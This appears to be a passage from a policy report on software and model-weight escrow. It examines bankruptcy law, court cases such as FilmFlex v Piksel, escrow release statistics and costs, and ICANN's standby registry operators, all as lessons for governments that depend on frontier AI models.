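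A customer that already has the software is much safer. Before Inslaw went bankrupt in 1985, it had installed its case-tracking program in 22 offices of United States Attorneys, the federal prosecutors. The Justice Department kept using the program and installed it in 23 more. A lower court found that this violated the stay. In 1991 the appeals court disagreed, holding that the stay doesn't apply merely because someone already in possession of property disputes the bankrupt company's rights in it. Inslaw could still sue over the contract or its trade secrets. By the same reasoning, a government that received weights before the developer filed for bankruptcy would be in a stronger position than one still waiting for the escrow agent to release them.

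Section 365(e) restricts the release conditions themselves. It generally prevents anyone from ending or changing an executory contract, or a right under it, solely because the other party is insolvent, has filed for bankruptcy or has a trustee. Lawyers call contract terms that try to do this *ipso facto* clauses, and a clause that releases the source code on the day the vendor files for bankruptcy looks very much like one.

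Such clauses remain common. Contreras suggests several possible reasons, including habit and the possibility that they are valid in other countries. Lawyers disagree about how the rule affects escrow. Westermeier thinks a clause requiring delivery of the source code on bankruptcy is enforceable because of a 1988 amendment to the Bankruptcy Code. Raymond found no clear answer in the statute or the cases and thought a trustee could plausibly challenge a release based only on the bankruptcy filing.

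The parties can avoid much of this argument by choosing a different condition. Raymond recommends releasing the deposit when the trustee rejects the licence or the vendor materially breaches its maintenance duties. For instance, a clause could entitle the customer to the source code if the vendor leaves a critical fault unrepaired for ten days. Such a clause depends on the vendor's conduct and would apply whatever its finances.

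A release condition based on new ownership can fail in bankruptcy too. The Code limits clauses that change a contract because the trustee has transferred it to someone else. According to Raymond, a trustee could use this rule to block a release when a new company takes over the licence.

### Section 365(n)

Congress responded to the Lubrizol decision with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. The section applies when a trustee rejects a contract in which the bankrupt company licensed "intellectual property" to a customer. The customer can treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to.

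A customer that keeps its rights under the licence also keeps its rights under "any agreement supplementary to" it. The Senate's report on the bill used escrow to explain this phrase, and gave source code as an example of an "embodiment" of intellectual property. The American law firm Skadden (2010) describes embodiments as tangible objects, including electronic media, in which the property is recorded. If the customer asks in writing, the trustee must hand over any copy the contracts entitle the customer to, and must not interfere with the customer's right to obtain one "from another entity", such as an escrow agent.

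Until the trustee rejects the contract, the customer can demand in writing that the trustee either perform it or provide the material that the contracts promise. In both cases, the trustee must not interfere with the customer's other rights. Without this rule, a trustee could defeat the law by delaying the decision on whether to reject the contract.

Drafting still matters because simple clauses remove arguments that a trustee might otherwise make. The Iron Mountain form in Louisiana states that it is supplementary to the main contract under section 365(n). VITA recommends the same wording to Virginia's buyers, and a statement that a customer doesn't end the agreement by failing to assert its rights under the section.

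The law can also help foreign customers. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian public utility, had ordered customised software from an American company, EI International, under a contract governed by Ontario law. When EI went bankrupt and rejected the contract, the American court applied American bankruptcy law, which let Ontario Hydro keep the software. Ontario Hydro had also claimed $3,631,533 in compensation, mostly for the cost of fixing faults and omissions, but because it kept the software, the court limited its claim to what it had spent before the bankruptcy.

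Foreign customers face another uncertainty. The Code's definition of intellectual property refers to copyrights and patents under American statutes. Westermeier warns that the definition doesn't appear to cover foreign copyrights and patents, although it covers trade secrets without geographical limit.

### What section 365(n) leaves out

Even when a customer keeps its rights, the trustee owes it no maintenance, training, new versions or protection against lawsuits, because the law expressly excludes most rights to make the vendor perform the contract. Westermeier concludes that even a customer with the source code may find its rights insufficient, because it may be unable to support the software without the vendor's help.

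The customer also keeps only the rights it had immediately before the filing. If a developer filed for bankruptcy in March and finished training a new model in May, its customers would have no claim to the new weights under section 365(n). They would receive the deposited model and could not expect corrections to it.

The law still requires the customer to make "royalty payments", a term courts have read broadly. In a 1994 case over a vending machine for French fries, the customer had stopped paying its monthly licence fee because of an alleged design defect, and argued that the fee wasn't a royalty. The court held that it was, so the customer owed $350,000 in overdue payments and a further $400,000 in instalments.

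The same court did not decide whether a customer could deduct the part of a fee that paid for services the vendor no longer provided. For users of a hosted model, much money would depend on the answer, because their fees cover both access to the model and the computing needed to run it. Westermeier advises the parties to set a separate royalty in advance and suggests 10 to 20 percent of the annual maintenance fee as a reasonable amount for software without support. A contract for a frontier model could likewise state a price for the weights alone.

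It is less clear whether section 365(n) applies to hosted services at all. A customer that sends requests to a vendor's servers has bought a service and may have no licence to any copy of the software. Frost Brown Todd's *Maximizing Bankruptcy Protection in Software and SaaS Agreements* warns that a customer could lose both access to the application and its data if the cloud provider rejects the contract.

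The First Circuit's *In re Tempnology* supports the same conclusion. A distributor had the exclusive right to sell products made with a bankrupt company's patented cooling technology. The court held that the products were neither intellectual property nor an embodiment of it, so section 365(n) didn't preserve that right. A trustee could compare a hosted model's answers to those products, since the customer pays for what the technology produces but has no right to the technology itself. Cooley's *A Reminder Of The Limits Of Section 365(n) Protection* similarly concludes from a New Hampshire bankruptcy decision that the section's limits are most serious where a contract's central purpose isn't to license technology.

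Even if a court counted access to a hosted model as a licence, the customer would gain little. The access is worthless unless someone runs the servers, and section 365(n) doesn't force the trustee to run them. A customer needs a present licence to copy and run the weights after a release, and an escrow agreement that gives it the copy. With both, it could exercise its rights without the vendor's cooperation.

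The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in the Tempnology case gives customers some further protection. The distributor had a licence to use the company's trademarks, which the Code's definition of intellectual property omits. The court ruled that rejecting a contract has the same effect as breaching it and doesn't cancel a licence already granted, so the customer could keep doing whatever the licence allowed. This reasoning might protect a customer that already held a licence to model weights, even if the weights fell outside the definition. It is less clear that the reasoning would help the customer obtain a copy it had never received.

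The trustee may also sell the property rather than reject the contract, and section 363(f) of the Code allows some sales free of other people's interests. In 2003 an appeals court held that a buyer could acquire land free of a tenant's lease, despite a rule that protects tenants when a trustee rejects a lease. Raymond reports concern that a court could treat software licences the same way. A customer that learned of a planned sale would need to object quickly and ask the court to protect its interest.

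### English law

English law gives the customer fewer special rights but also restricts release less. It has no general ban on clauses triggered by a vendor's insolvency, although courts may refuse to enforce one designed to keep assets from creditors. A 2020 rule limits suppliers' ability to end contracts when their customers become insolvent, but it doesn't stop a customer from using a release condition against an insolvent supplier.

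The Escrow London agreement can therefore list specific insolvency events. They include the appointment of an administrator, who tries to rescue the company or get a better result for its creditors, and a resolution to wind the company up. Several of these events leave a public record, so an insolvent vendor would find it hard to deny that they happened.

England has no equivalent of section 365(n). A liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, and a customer generally needs the administrator's consent or the court's permission to sue a company in administration. The customer has to rely on the rights already in the licence and escrow agreement, which is another reason to grant the licence at the start. A British customer of an American developer might find that American law governs the bankruptcy, as Ontario Hydro did.

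### Model weights in a bankruptcy

Bankruptcy lawyers have only begun to consider what would happen to a failed AI company's models. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) notes that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor bankruptcy practice has fully adapted to AI. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (February 2026), list trained models and model weights among the assets an AI company's estate might contain. They stress that bankruptcy doesn't enlarge the company's rights, so the estate faces the same limits if the company never owned a model or agreed not to transfer it.

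They examined two kinds of company. The first has adapted another developer's closed model and holds the resulting files, but needs that developer's permission to transfer them. The second only has access to an outside model through an API, and its bankruptcy estate may have little to sell beyond a contract it can't assign. A customer that put either company's product in escrow could find that the most important component belonged to someone else.

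Chafetz and colleagues say in a footnote that they deliberately left out the company that both develops and provides its own model, which is the kind of company that would deposit weights in a frontier escrow. Its ownership of the weights should be simpler, though perhaps not complete, because it may have trained the model on data whose licence restricts commercial use of anything made with it. According to Chafetz and colleagues, nobody has yet directly addressed how such restrictions apply to AI training.

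Weights also may not count as "intellectual property" under section 365(n). Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that the Code's definition covers only listed categories, and only to the extent that other law already protects them. Morgan Lewis was discussing AI-generated content, which may lack copyright if no human contributed enough to it. The same doubt could extend to weights, because no programmer writes them.

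Closed weights fit better under trade secrets, another of the listed categories. They are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and a confidential escrow deposit is consistent with keeping them secret. If a court agreed that they were trade secrets, a licensee could invoke section 365(n) to obtain them from the agent. A leak that made the weights public could end the trade secret, and with it this protection. The government might then be able to find a copy elsewhere, though not necessarily a lawful one.

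A trustee would have a strong reason to fight over these questions, because the weights could be among the estate's most valuable assets and a buyer would probably pay more for them if no government had the right to a copy. Richmond Metal Finishers rejected Lubrizol's licence for much the same reason.

### Builder.ai

The best-known AI bankruptcy so far, that of Builder.ai, left these questions unanswered. The British start-up sold AI-assisted app development, had Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its backers, and was once worth about $1.5 billion. On 20 May 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reported that a lender had taken $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving $5 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025), the seizure happened partly because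 the company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300 percent.

Builder.ai's parent, Engineer.ai, filed for Chapter 7 liquidation in Delaware with more than $50 million in liabilities (Zigterman, 2025, *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges*). Legal commentators disagree about the case's name and filing date. Chafetz and colleagues cite *In re Builder.ai Global Inc.*, filed on 15 June, while Morgan Lewis cites *In re Engineer.ai Corp.*, filed on 2 June, which matches the news reports.

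Morgan Lewis concluded that the case did little to advance the law because it centred on alleged fraud and business failure. Much of the attention went to accusations that the company had exaggerated its AI and used human programmers to do the work. By October 2025, Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) was reporting on a criminal investigation into possible wire and securities fraud. The case produced no notable dispute over who owned model weights, whether a customer could keep using them or whether section 365(n) covered them.

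Thirteen days passed between the report of the seizure and the date on the bankruptcy filing. A customer that requested release of the deposit on the day of the report would still have been waiting under either the Louisiana form or the Escrow London agreement when the company filed. Under American law, the customer would then have had to deal with the automatic stay.

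## What happened when customers tried to enforce escrow

Disputes over escrowed source code rarely reach a court. The fullest judgment is from an English case between FilmFlex Movies, which ran a video-on-demand service, and Piksel, which had built its software. Piksel was solvent and still trading, so the case is a better guide than a bankruptcy case to what might happen if a frontier developer refused to serve a government.

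### FilmFlex v Piksel

FilmFlex streamed films for companies such as Virgin Media, TalkTalk and EE, which offered them to their own subscribers. Piksel began developing its streaming platform for FilmFlex in 2007 and maintained it. FilmFlex paid more than £7 million for the work.

Their main contract, signed in June 2012, divided ownership of the software by date. Piksel owned everything written before 24 June 2011 and gave FilmFlex a permanent licence to run, copy and modify it. FilmFlex owned whatever Piksel wrote for it after that date. Piksel also had to put the source code in escrow with NCC. The release conditions included Piksel's insolvency, a change in its ownership, and FilmFlex's appointment of another company to work on the platform.

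Later that year, both companies signed a separate escrow agreement with NCC, on NCC's printed terms. Its release conditions were much narrower, covering insolvency, the closure of the business and some failures to keep the software up to date, but not the appointment of another developer. The High Court (2015) later found no evidence that anyone had discussed the difference.

In May 2014 Vubiquity, which Piksel regarded as a direct competitor, bought FilmFlex. That September FilmFlex asked for the source code written since 2011, and Piksel sent a file that FilmFlex considered useless. On 10 November FilmFlex learned that Virgin Media wanted its subscribers to be able to buy films as well as rent them. A week later FilmFlex appointed a new developer, Aditi Technologies. The appointment met one of the release conditions in the main contract, and FilmFlex went to court on 24 November.

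FilmFlex first asked the court to let Aditi examine the code before the trial. Piksel objected that Aditi, a potential competitor, could never unlearn what it read. As an example, it cited the part of the program that decides whether a viewer may watch a particular film, which Piksel had refined over ten years. FilmFlex replied that every video service has something similar.

In *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd* (2014), Mr Justice Barling of the High Court refused the request on 12 December. He thought money could probably compensate FilmFlex, which had already estimated its losses. It expected to spend $3.1 million on building a new platform and moving its customers, and to lose more than £2 million in profit over five years if Virgin Media went elsewhere. Piksel's accounts suggested it could pay. But if a competitor learned Piksel's methods, Piksel's loss would be almost impossible to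 calculate. Barling also thought FilmFlex had exaggerated the urgency, since one of its original reasons for haste was a trade show in Las Vegas.

At the trial in February 2015, Piksel's barrister summed up its position as "escrow or nothing and in the events which have happened, it's nothing". Piksel argued that the code could come only from NCC, under the escrow agreement, and that none of the conditions in that agreement had been met. FilmFlex accepted that it couldn't claim the code directly from NCC, but argued that Piksel had to join it in instructing NCC to hand over the deposit.

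Mrs Justice Rose agreed. She held that NCC would have to release the code if both companies told it to, and that the main contract obliged Piksel to give that instruction once FilmFlex had appointed another developer. Piksel argued that the later escrow agreement had replaced the earlier list of conditions. Rose saw no sign that FilmFlex had meant to give up such valuable rights by signing a printed form, which included rules for vendors who were individuals or partnerships and an incorrect declaration that Piksel owned all of the software. If the two contracts did conflict, she preferred the main contract, because the companies had chosen its wording themselves.

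She also ruled for FilmFlex on two other grounds. One clause of the main contract gave FilmFlex "access" to the source code on request. Piksel took this to mean that FilmFlex could look at the code on a server. FilmFlex's barrister replied that hotel guests with access to a swimming pool are allowed to swim in it. The program had about three million lines, and an expert witness said the only realistic way to change it was to edit and compile the source code. Rose concluded that access had to include a copy.

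The remaining ground was the licence itself. Piksel argued that it didn't have to hand over the source code, just as the buyer of a painting doesn't have to return it to the artist who owns the copyright. Rose rejected the comparison because Piksel would still have its own copy after sending one to FilmFlex. FilmFlex had a right to modify the software but couldn't do so without the source code, and it had no other way to get it, so the contract implied that Piksel must supply it. The same reasoning could help a government whose contract let it run and modify a model's weights, but it would do little for one that had only paid to send requests to the developer's servers.

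FilmFlex was therefore entitled to a copy that it could keep, change and pass to another company without involving Piksel. The ruling came about three months after FilmFlex went to court and five months after its first request, even though the court had expedited the trial.

The Malaysian law firm Lee Hishammuddin Allen & Gledhill, writing on Mondaq, blamed the dispute on the mismatch between the two lists of release conditions. FilmFlex won because of terms it had negotiated in the main contract. Under NCC's standard terms alone, it would have had no claim to the deposit.

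### Other court orders for source code

An English court acted faster in 2001, in a case with no escrow agreement. Psychometric Services (PSL), which tested job applicants, had hired Merant to build websites where applicants could take its tests from home. Merant first quoted £195,000. By the time the two companies fell out, PSL had paid more than £700,000, and Merant claimed another £960,000. The sites still had faults, and PSL wanted a different developer to fix them.

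Pinsent Masons' *Psychometric Services Limited v Merant International Limited* explains why Mr Justice Laddie ordered Merant to hand over the source code before any trial. The contract gave PSL a reasonable claim to the code, and both sides agreed that PSL would probably go into liquidation without it. Merant would then lose its £960,000 anyway, so handing over the code couldn't make its position worse. Pinsent Masons noted that, oddly, a financially stronger customer might have been refused.

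FilmFlex was such a customer. A government would be too, but it couldn't argue that it was about to go out of business. It would have to show some other harm that money couldn't repair, such as hospitals being unable to work without the model. The developer could argue, at least as strongly as Piksel did, that a court could never be sure of undoing the release.

Other customers have failed to get court orders before trial. Simmons & Simmons' *Delivery up of code on termination of an IT infrastructure project* describes a customer, TL, that wanted its source code after a contract ended. The court refused because it lacked the required "high degree of assurance" that TL would win at trial. TL had applied before filing its claim, and termination alone did not entitle it to the code under the contract.

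A clear contract can also protect a customer that already has the code. JMC's contract for a program called TopAir allowed JMC to give the source code to another maintenance company if the vendor, AeroComputer, became insolvent. IBS Technologies later sought an order against APM Technologies, which employed a maintenance specialist. According to Pinsent Masons' *IBS Technologies (Pvt) Limited v APM Technologies SA And Another*, the judge relied on JMC's contract in ruling against IBS on this point. He also considered that the order would effectively have stopped APM's main business.

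Customers with nothing in writing can wait much longer. Perry Group, a New Zealand company, commissioned a database from Pacific Software without a formal contract and asked for the source code in August 2001. Pacific Software was still refusing 21 months later, when the New Zealand Court of Appeal decided *Pacific Software Technology v Perry Group* (2003). The judges had to consider whether source code was a kind of property that someone could wrongfully withhold.

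The American cases that Raymond reviews mostly concern whether a bankrupt vendor can end a licence, rather than whether an agent should release a deposit. In 1983, for example, a bankruptcy court refused to let Petur U.S.A. Instrument reject a licence because doing so would have ruined a profitable business that relied on it. Two years later, the Lubrizol court gave no weight to that kind of harm. Section 365(n) then restored some protection to licensees.

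### North Carolina's voting machines

In the 2004 election, a voting system made by UniLect lost more than 4,500 ballots, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2005), an American digital rights group. North Carolina later legally required escrow from anyone selling voting machines to the state, and EFF took part in the litigation that followed.

The state's 2005 law required vendors to put all the software relevant to a voting system in escrow, along with a list of the programmers who wrote it. Officials were supposed to review the code for security and accuracy before they certified a machine. So unlike an ordinary beneficiary, the state wanted to read the deposit immediately.

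Diebold, one of the manufacturers, sued for an exemption. It said it had no right to hand over the code for Microsoft Windows, which its machines ran on, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Diebold Threatens to Pull Out of North Carolina*. The court dismissed the case, which left Diebold open to prosecution if it broke the law.

On 1 December 2005 North Carolina's Board of Elections nevertheless certified Diebold and two other vendors. EFF sued the board on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a local campaigner. According to the complaint, as described in Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C*, none of the vendors had supplied source code for the third-party software in their machines. A Diebold spokesman said the state had concluded that no vendor could comply. The court refused to intervene.

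Diebold withdrew anyway, because it couldn't meet the 22 December escrow deadline. EFF reports that as Diebold left, it offered to help the state "revise" the law so that every vendor could comply.

North Carolina had more power over its vendors than most customers do, since it could keep them out of the market. It still didn't get Diebold's code, and its own officials were willing to certify machines without a full deposit. But the state had two other certified vendors, whereas a government that depended on one frontier model might be unable to enforce an escrow law, because the developer could leave, as Diebold did.

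### How often agents release deposits

The most specific figures on releases come from Frank Bruno of Iron Mountain, who spoke to company lawyers in the Association of Corporate Counsel's 2005 webcast *Protecting Intellectual Property through a Best Practice Technology Escrow Program*. He said Iron Mountain had released one or two deposits a month in the 1990s, but 10 to 20 a month over the previous three or four years. Bruno was promoting escrow, and a sharp rise in releases helped his case.

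He didn't say how many agreements the company managed, so the rate of release is hard to work out. NCC Group, which later bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, has said it protects 16,000 organisations. If an agent with that many customers made 120 to 240 releases a year, the annual rate would be 0.75 to 1.5 percent, and a customer would have a 7 to 14 percent chance of a release over ten years.

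This is a very rough estimate, because it combines two companies' figures from different decades. Iron Mountain alone probably had fewer customers than the merged business, which would make the true rate higher. If some customers had several agreements, the rate per agreement would be lower. Releases are certainly rare compared with deposits. NCC Group said in *Assuring Business Critical Applications* (2022) that it processed more than 10,000 deposits a year.

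It is even harder to tell how often the recipient kept the software running. Escrow agents have published success stories but no success rate, and they have little reason to advertise releases that failed. In Escode's *IDG research*, an Iron Mountain executive described a publishing company that had invested in a software developer which then ran out of money. The publisher obtained the code and hired some of the developer's engineers to continue the work. In a second case, a healthcare organisation received the code for a customised system after the vendor's new owner stopped supporting it. Bruno also mentioned a film production company that quickly redeployed its special-effects software after the vendor quit. None of these accounts names the customer.

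Iron Mountain's tests of deposits give some idea of how often customers could rebuild software from escrow. In 2005 Bruno reported that the company had been unable to build 15 percent of the deposits it tried to compile, and had needed the vendor's help with 80 percent. Assuming that the failures were among the deposits that needed help, 20 percent built without help and 65 percent built with it. If released deposits were similar, between 20 and 85 percent of recipients could rebuild their software, depending on whether they found people who knew it. Iron Mountain's later figure, that 92 percent of deposits needed programmers' input, would lower the bottom of that range to 8 percent.

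NCC Group says in *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) that more than half of the customers it asked about recent releases had hired programmers from the defunct vendor. A government that obtained weights from a hostile but solvent developer would probably face odds closer to the lower figure, because the developer would still employ its engineers.

### Why so few cases reach court

Lawyers who comment on FilmFlex, including Lee in *Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements* and the law firm Fieldfisher, remark on how few escrow cases there are. One explanation is that a release request gets a vendor to repair a neglected fault without a court case, because the vendor realises it could lose control of its source code. Bruno hoped that release requests would work this way, and Raymond notes that customers often see escrow as a way to gain leverage over the vendor.

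Some large customers clearly think escrow is worth the trouble. Max Iori, a lawyer at JPMorgan Chase, said in the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Implementing a Best Practice Technology Escrow Program for Your Organization’s IP* (2006) that the bank had agreed on a standard escrow contract with Iron Mountain and presented it to vendors. He considered a vendor's failure to support the software one of the most important release conditions.

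The other explanation is that customers seldom find escrow usable. A vendor can usually block a release with a letter, and a customer facing months of arbitration may buy different software instead, which would also leave no court record.

NCC Group says only 0.688 percent of releases went to arbitration over two decades. At 120 to 240 releases a year, that would be one or two arbitrations annually. But the figure leaves out customers who gave up when the vendor objected, so it can't show how well enforcement worked. A better test would compare the number of requests that ended because the vendor resumed support with the number that customers abandoned. Escrow agents don't appear to publish either number.

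In Bruno's figures, 22 percent of releases followed a vendor's closure and 20 percent followed a bankruptcy. In another 9 percent, the vendor itself asked for the release, often because it was winding down. So in about half of the releases, probably nobody had much interest in resisting.

Lack of support accounted for a further 30 percent. Escrow can therefore work against a vendor that still exists, though many of these vendors may have lost interest in the product, as the healthcare organisation's supplier had. Piksel had a valuable program that a competitor was asking for, and it didn't cooperate even when faced with a release. Escrow seems to work best when the vendor loses little by handing over the code. A frontier developer would lose a great deal, so a government should expect it to fight a release.

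### Whether escrow is worth its cost

Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, asked whether escrow was "an exercise in futility". He argued that software has a limited life, so a customer may replace a program before needing the deposit. He also noted that deposits were rarely released and that open-source software was becoming more common, and he criticised the limited liability and confidentiality protection that agents offered. He advised buyers to at least be wary.

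People who negotiate or sell escrow have also raised doubts. In the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Contract Corner*, Pillion suggests asking whether a release would be an effective remedy before spending time negotiating for one. Bruno warned that most customers should be very careful about taking over source code. Unless they were large and technically skilled, he said, they often caused problems that they then had to pay the vendor to fix.

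Practitioners reply that most of these failures are avoidable. NCC Group compares escrow to insurance, which customers buy in the hope of never using it, and recommends verification for anyone worried about an incomplete deposit. The Society for Computers and Law blames unsuitable standard terms and poor management of the agreement. It suggests allowing vendors to object only when there is a genuine dispute, and adding earlier release conditions, such as a fall in the vendor's cash below an agreed amount. These changes would help, but only customers with enough bargaining power can obtain them.

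NCC Group has offered British public bodies a cloud escrow service for £1,805 a licence a year. The table uses that price and the rates estimated above to show roughly how much customers would pay in total for each release, and for each release that let the recipient rebuild the software. It leaves out verification and legal fees.

| | If 1.5% of customers have a release each year | If 0.75% do |
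| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees paid per release | £120,000 | £241,000 |
| Fees per successful rebuild, if 85% succeed | £142,000 | £283,000 |
| Fees per successful rebuild, if 20% succeed | £602,000 | £1,203,000 |

FilmFlex's estimate of $3.1 million for a new platform, about £2 million at the time, is well above all of these amounts. Bruno also described a food-service company that had spent $15 million replacing ten important applications after their vendors disappeared, an average of $1.5 million each. Escrow would have been good value for that company on the favourable assumptions and close to break-even on the worst ones. For a program that costs £50,000 to replace, escrow would be poor value on any of these assumptions.

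## Escrow combined with an operator ready to take over

Unlike an installed program, a hosted service stops when nobody runs the machines. Running it takes servers, staff on call and people who have practised operating it, which a customer can't assemble on the day of the failure. A standby operator is an organisation prepared in advance to take over if the usual provider stops. The Dutch contract for ScreenIT relied on the existing host to continue, but a standby operator could help even if the host had also stopped operating.

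Internet domain registries have the best-tested arrangement of this kind. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com or .info. Other companies, called registrars, sell the names to the public. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the system, requires registries and registrars to put their data in escrow and keeps standby operators under contract in case a registry fails. It put most of this in place only after a registrar called RegisterFly collapsed in 2007.

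### RegisterFly

The registrar RegisterFly managed about a million domain names for some 100,000 customers. In 2006 its systems began to fail while its two owners fought over the company. Customers lost names that RegisterFly hadn't renewed, and many couldn't move their names to another registrar. ICANN sent two employees to the company's offices to copy its registration data, but RegisterFly refused to let them in (ICANN, *Registerfly and Registrars*, 2007).

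An escrow agent should already have had that data. ICANN's contract with registrars had required escrow since 2000, but ICANN had never set up the system, as Levine (2007) complained in *Registerfly Victims Really Stuck*. In a message that Fergie (2007) quoted in *Interesting new dns failures*, Levine added that ICANN was only then inviting bids from escrow agents, seven years late.

ICANN had to improvise. According to its *RegisterFly Update* (2007), it collected records from RegisterFly's technical suppliers, arranged for the registries to block deletions of names, and sued for the customer database. The records still had gaps, largely because many customers had used proxy services that hid their identities.

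On 9 May 2007 a federal court held RegisterFly in contempt for failing to hand over complete data. ICANN still couldn't transfer the customers to another registrar. RegisterFly had taken the termination of its contract to arbitration and kept its accreditation in the meantime, according to a summary by the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for these domains. On 29 May the registrar GoDaddy made a deal with RegisterFly to take over its domain names. That was almost six months after ICANN's executives had last met RegisterFly's to demand improvements.

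RegisterFly's customers could switch to other registrars. Only one company runs each registry, however, so if it fails, every website and email address under that registry's domain ending could stop working. Neylon (2007) reported in *ICANN Getting Worried About Registries and Registrars* that RegisterFly's collapse and a "close call" at the .travel registry had made people ask what would happen if a registry failed.

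### Data in a common format

When ICANN allowed hundreds of new domain name endings in the 2010s, it required their registries to send an escrow agent a deposit every day, in a format ICANN specifies. The deposit contains the registration data (the names, their holders and the technical details needed to direct traffic to them) but not the registry's software.

A standby operator doesn't need that software, because it already has its own. ICANN's three current standby operators are Nominet, CIRA and CNNIC, which run the national domains of Britain, Canada and China. Registries do much the same job using the same technical standards, so Nominet can load another registry's data into a system its staff already use daily, without having to compile or decipher the other registry's code.

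The common format also makes verification easier. *Registry Outreach Contractual Compliance*, a set of ICANN slides from 2016, describes audits in which ICANN staff compare the number of names in a deposit with the number in the live system and in the registry's monthly report, and check a sample of individual records against the public ones. An escrow agent testing source code would have to build the program before making a similar comparison.

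Frontier models have no equivalent of this common format. Open-weight models come in a few widely used file formats, but each developer of closed models has its own serving stack, and a rival might need to do a lot of work to load the weights into its own software. A standby operator for a frontier model would probably have to learn how to run that particular model in advance.

### Standby operators under contract

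ICANN's *Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Agreement* (2019), its contract with CIRA, shows what a standby operator must do to be prepared. CIRA had 180 days to provide an agreed capacity for handling traffic. ICANN couldn't assign CIRA a failed registry until CIRA had passed a readiness inspection, and can audit CIRA up to twice a year. If CIRA faces bankruptcy proceedings, it must tell ICANN immediately.

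In an emergency, an ICANN official called the event director arranges for the escrow agent to release the data to the standby operator, which takes instructions from that official. Unlike the beneficiary of an ordinary software escrow, the standby operator doesn't have to justify the release to the agent over the vendor's objections. It must keep making escrow deposits after it takes over, so that a current copy exists if it also fails, whereas a release ends the escrow under the Iron Mountain form used in Louisiana.

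The operators practise at least once a year by simulating the transfer of a registry's main functions to the standby operator. ICANN's *SSR2 Implementation Documentation* lists the two main aims as meeting the required service levels and finding and resolving discrepancies between the sources of data. The second aim is sensible because a registry in trouble may well have inconsistent records.

Each registry provides a financial guarantee in advance, which ICANN can use to pay the standby operator if the registry fails. Domain Incite, a domain industry news site, reported that ICANN's board refused in 2023 to waive this requirement for companies that run a domain ending for their own brand, because ICANN would have had no fund to draw on if one of them needed the standby operator.

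The emergency operator takes over only five functions. It directs traffic to the registered names, runs the system through which registrars add and change them, and provides the public directory of who holds each name (Whois). It also maintains the escrow deposits and the digital signatures that let computers check that a domain's records are genuine. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* explains that the operator does not provide extras such as web hosting, and the contract with CIRA excludes customer support. Setting these limits beforehand makes the operator's job much smaller. A government preparing a standby service for a frontier model could likewise decide which uses to restore first, such as those in hospitals, and which to leave until later.

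### What triggers a takeover

ICANN monitors the registries with its own probes, and its contracts limit how long each function can be down in a week. Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* reproduces the limits:

| Function | Downtime in a week that allows a takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Directing traffic to domain names | 4 hours |
| Digital signatures | 4 hours |
| Registering and changing names | 24 hours |
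| Public directory of name holders | 24 hours |
| Escrow deposits | No hourly limit; a takeover is possible once any of several conditions for releasing the deposit is met |

These conditions are far easier to prove than a "material breach" in a software contract. ICANN doesn't have to show why the service failed or whose fault it was.

ICANN can still choose not to act. The Russian company that runs .gdn had about 36 hours of directory downtime from 22 April 2022, well over the threshold for a takeover, and Domain Incite counted similar failures in 2018, 2019 and 2021. ICANN sent breach notices but left .gdn, which had about 11,000 names, with its operator. That may have been sensible, since the names seem to have kept working. But it means a customer can't count on a takeover whenever a service crosses the threshold.

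### The .wed takeover

The first registry to need a standby operator was .wed, which an American company called Atgron ran for couples who wanted a wedding website. It charged about $50 a year for the first two years and then $30,000 to renew, so that couples would give up their domains to other couples with the same names. Only one registrar agreed to sell .wed domains. Registrations peaked at about 300 in 2016 and had fallen to 39 by the end of 2017.

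Atgron's contract with the company that ran its technical systems was about to expire. According to Domain Incite, Atgron switched off its public directory for a week, which gave ICANN grounds to step in, because it hoped this would keep its customers' names working. On 8 December 2017 ICANN (2017) announced that it had appointed Nominet and that Nominet was restoring the service.

Atgron then fought the termination of its contract through mediation and arbitration, and lost only in October 2020. Customers' domain names worked throughout because ICANN had moved the service before the legal dispute was settled. RegisterFly's customers, by contrast, had been stuck while the company pursued arbitration. A government would also want to move a frontier model's service to a new operator before settling any legal dispute, though a developer would object that model weights are worth far more to a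 competitor than a registry's data.

Finding a permanent operator for .wed proved much harder. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives 12 months as the preferred limit for an emergency. In 2021, ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* announced a search for a successor. Domain Incite expected the search to amount to an auction, with any money left after costs going to Atgron. IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED*, last updated in January 2025, still listed the emergency service more than seven years after the takeover. Nominet had kept the 39 names working but essentially frozen.

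### Later takeovers

Nominet took over .desi, a domain ending aimed at South Asians, in October 2023. Its owner, a small company in Maryland, had given up that July, with 1,743 names registered.

On 3 July 2024, ICANN (2024) announced the next takeover, of the .nowruz registry, which had about a dozen domain names and belonged to a Turkish company, Asia Green IT System. The company's technical supplier, CoCCA, had ended their contract over a breach and then switched off services one by one. Garth Miller of CoCCA wrote in a comment on Domain Incite that these included the escrow deposits. A supplier in a payment dispute can therefore stop the deposits that customers would need if the dispute ended badly. Daily deposits limit the damage because ICANN can notice a missing one within days rather than after a quarter.

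The handover also depended on CoCCA's help. Nominet said .nowruz was the first takeover in which the digital signatures stayed intact, and credited close cooperation with ICANN and the outgoing provider. A standby operator can evidently restore a basic service alone but does better with the old provider's help. A frontier developer in dispute with a government might not give that help.

ICANN soon sent Asia Green's four other domain endings to Nominet, although none had customers. The seven takeovers to date covered about 1,800 names in total, while RegisterFly had more than 500 times as many. ICANN has shown that its procedure works, but no standby operator has yet had to rescue a large registry with millions of daily users.

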